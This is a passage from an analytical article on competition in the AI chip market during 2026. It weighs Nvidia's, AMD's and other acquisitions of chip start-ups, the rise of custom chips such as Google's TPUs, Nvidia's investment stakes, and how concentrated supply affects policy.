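Nvidia's deals are the most worrying. According to the senators' letter, an investor in Groq said in 2024 that customers found its chips much faster and cheaper than Nvidia's. The investor had an interest in saying so, and Groq's losses suggest that low prices were hard to sustain. But Groq was one of the few independent companies with a working alternative to the GPU, and it no longer develops chips. The deal removed a rival, though nobody can say how strong it would have become.

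Enfabrica did not make accelerators, so it was more a possible supplier to Nvidia's rivals than a rival itself. Companies that build systems from AMD's chips or their own need networking chips to connect them. If Enfabrica's would have been better than the alternatives, Nvidia's deal made those systems harder to improve. The deal's effect would be small if Broadcom or others sell equally good networking chips, which seems likely for most customers.

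AMD's purchase of Taalas could make the market less concentrated. Suppose Nvidia has 85% of the market and AMD 7%, and Taalas's technology helps AMD take three percentage points from Nvidia. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of concentration, would fall by 450 points, whereas adding a start-up with a 0.1% share to AMD would raise it by only 1.4. But Taalas had raised $169 million only months earlier and could probably have continued alone for some time, so customers might have ended up with two strong challengers to Nvidia instead of one. AMD's deal for Untether AI's team removed little competition because Untether was closing anyway.

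Microchip, an American maker of controllers and other parts for machines, completed its purchase of Hailo on 21 September 2026. Microchip already owned two businesses that make AI software, but Peddie thinks it bought Hailo because it lacked an accelerator. If so, the purchase did not combine two competing accelerators. Peddie expects Microchip to keep selling Hailo's chips as separate products. Industrial customers may benefit, because Microchip is known for keeping products on sale for decades.

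Hailo's independence mattered most to its smaller users. More than 10,000 developers use its chips, 80% of them on the cheap Raspberry Pi computer, while its buyer, Microchip, earns most of its money from industrial customers. The Dutch company NXP had bought Kinara, one of Hailo's competitors, about 18 months before the Hailo deal. Peddie counts three remaining independent firms in this part of the industry and four established companies that might buy them. Further purchases could reduce choice if the buyers sold accelerators only in bundles with their other parts.

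The two deals between start-ups mostly gave the buyers something they lacked. Rebellions, a South Korean chip designer, announced in June 2026 that it was buying SqueezeBits, whose software makes AI models run more efficiently. Rebellions wants to sell complete systems and not just chips, according to *AI chip startup Rebellions' acquisition of SqueezeBits signals push beyond hardware* (Wang, 2026). Weak software has held back many accelerators, so the deal addresses a real disadvantage. But if SqueezeBits also served users of other chips, those users may lose a supplier.

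Naveen Rao's company, Unconventional AI, paid an undisclosed amount in cash and shares for NeuReality, which designed chips to manage data flow in inference servers. Unconventional AI had raised $475 million in December 2025 at a valuation of $4.5 billion, according to The Algemeiner's *Unconventional AI Buys Israeli Chip Startup NeuReality to Speed Product Development* (2026). It aims to make AI chips 1,000 times more energy-efficient by imitating biological systems. That goal is distant, and an experienced team improves the company's chance of getting any product to market. The two deals are the easiest to defend because no established chip company gained from either.

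### Start-ups that remain independent

New money is still reaching AI chip start-ups. Peddie counts 181 AI processor companies, which offer 328 products and have raised more than $30 billion in venture capital and grants. Buyers have acquired 25 of them, or about 14%, and 14 have filed to go public. He considers so many companies unsustainable. Many would fail or merge even in a healthy market, so a fall in their number would not be evidence of harm.

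Axelera, a Dutch start-up, has remained independent and is moving into a larger market. It began with chips for cameras, robots and drones. In February 2026 it said it had reached 500 customers, and it raised $250 million from investors including BlackRock and Samsung's venture arm. In November it was reportedly in talks to raise another $400 million (Dina, 2026, *Dutch chipmaker Axelera reportedly in talks to raise another $400M*). Axelera is also developing a design for data centres, with an EU grant of up to €61.6 million.

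Axelera's progress is encouraging for competition, but funding is weak evidence of it because investors may finance a start-up in the hope of selling it to Nvidia. Cerebras's stock listing is stronger evidence because it let investors sell their shares without the company being sold to a competitor. But nearly all of these companies still have tiny sales compared with Nvidia's. Even many small suppliers do little to limit Nvidia's prices if none can deliver enough chips for a large customer.

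### Chips that customers design themselves

Google is a much larger challenge to Nvidia than any start-up. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second, according to *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You). The total computing capacity shipped doubled because the newer chips are more powerful.

Google has also found outside customers for its TPUs. OpenAI said in October that it planned to buy them, and Oracle became the first other large cloud company to offer them, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The AI developer Anthropic has about $400 billion in computing commitments that depend on TPUs. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom began shipping OpenAI's own chip in 2026.

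Tom's Hardware cites a forecast that servers with custom chips will make up 27.8% of AI server shipments in 2026. Shipments of custom chips are expected to grow by 44.6%, compared with 16.1% for GPUs that any customer can buy. AMD is also winning orders. Oracle planned to install 50,000 of AMD's newest processors in a first deployment, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*.

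These alternatives limit what Nvidia could gain from removing Groq as a competitor. A customer as large as OpenAI can now turn to Google, AMD, Cerebras or its own chip if Nvidia raises its prices. But Google and Amazon still spend most of their investment budgets on Nvidia's products, according to 虎嗅网. *The 10 Hottest AI Chips Of 2026* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia expects sales of up to $428 billion this financial year and growth of 75% in the next.

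In-house chips may also shift concentration from chip sellers to chip owners. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A small AI company that avoids Nvidia by renting Google's TPUs is buying from a competitor in AI models, a conflict it would not have with an independent chip designer.

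### Nvidia's stakes in other companies

Nvidia also gains influence through investments. It spent $17.5 billion on shares and other securities of private companies in its 2026 financial year, according to Bloomberg, slightly more than the roughly $17 billion it agreed to pay in the Groq deal. Not all of this money went to chip companies, and much of Nvidia's influence comes from investing in its customers.

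Critics call some of these investments circular because the customer may spend the money on Nvidia's chips. Such an investment works partly like a discount. At a gross margin of 75%, chips that Nvidia sells for $1 billion cost it about $250 million to supply. If Nvidia invests $1 billion in a customer that spends it all on Nvidia's chips, the deal costs Nvidia about $250 million, and it receives shares in return. 虎嗅网 puts the margin of Nvidia's closest competitor about 20 points lower, so the same offer would cost that company about $450 million. A start-up with little cash could not make such an offer.

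Investments could also affect who gets scarce chips. According to the senators' letter, competition authorities in the United States and Europe have examined complaints about Nvidia, including that it gives priority to companies in which it owns shares. Such favouritism would pressure other customers to accept Nvidia's investment, but the complaints do not prove that it occurred.

A stake in a competitor such as d-Matrix can help or harm competition. It may fund the start-up's next tape-out and keep an independent product on the market, but it may also give Nvidia confidential information or make the start-up reluctant to compete with Nvidia's main business. The ordinary concentration index does not count minority stakes. A version that economists have adapted for shared ownership would rise by less than one point if a company with 85% of the market took a passive 10% stake in one with 0.1%.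 As with acquihires, the start-up's prospects and the contract terms matter far more than its current market share.

### Concentrated supply and AI policy

When the industry is concentrated, governments need to apply rules to fewer companies. TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, three companies make most of their memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. The United States and its allies have used this concentration to restrict China's access to chips, as Epoch AI's overview of the industry describes. Smugglers have evaded some of the restrictions, and Epoch AI's central estimate is that they had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing capacity.

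Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all depend on TSMC already, so a government that can regulate TSMC's customers gains little additional control when one of them acquihires a small chip designer.

The drawback of concentration is that a design fault or a shortage at Nvidia can delay AI developers around the world, many of whom already want more chips than they can get. The senators argue that Nvidia "effectively controls which companies can compete in AI". This is an exaggeration for Google, which has its own TPUs, but closer to the truth for a young company with no chips of its own. While independent, Groq offered customers a small alternative to both Nvidia and TSMC, because it had chosen Samsung to make its newer chips.
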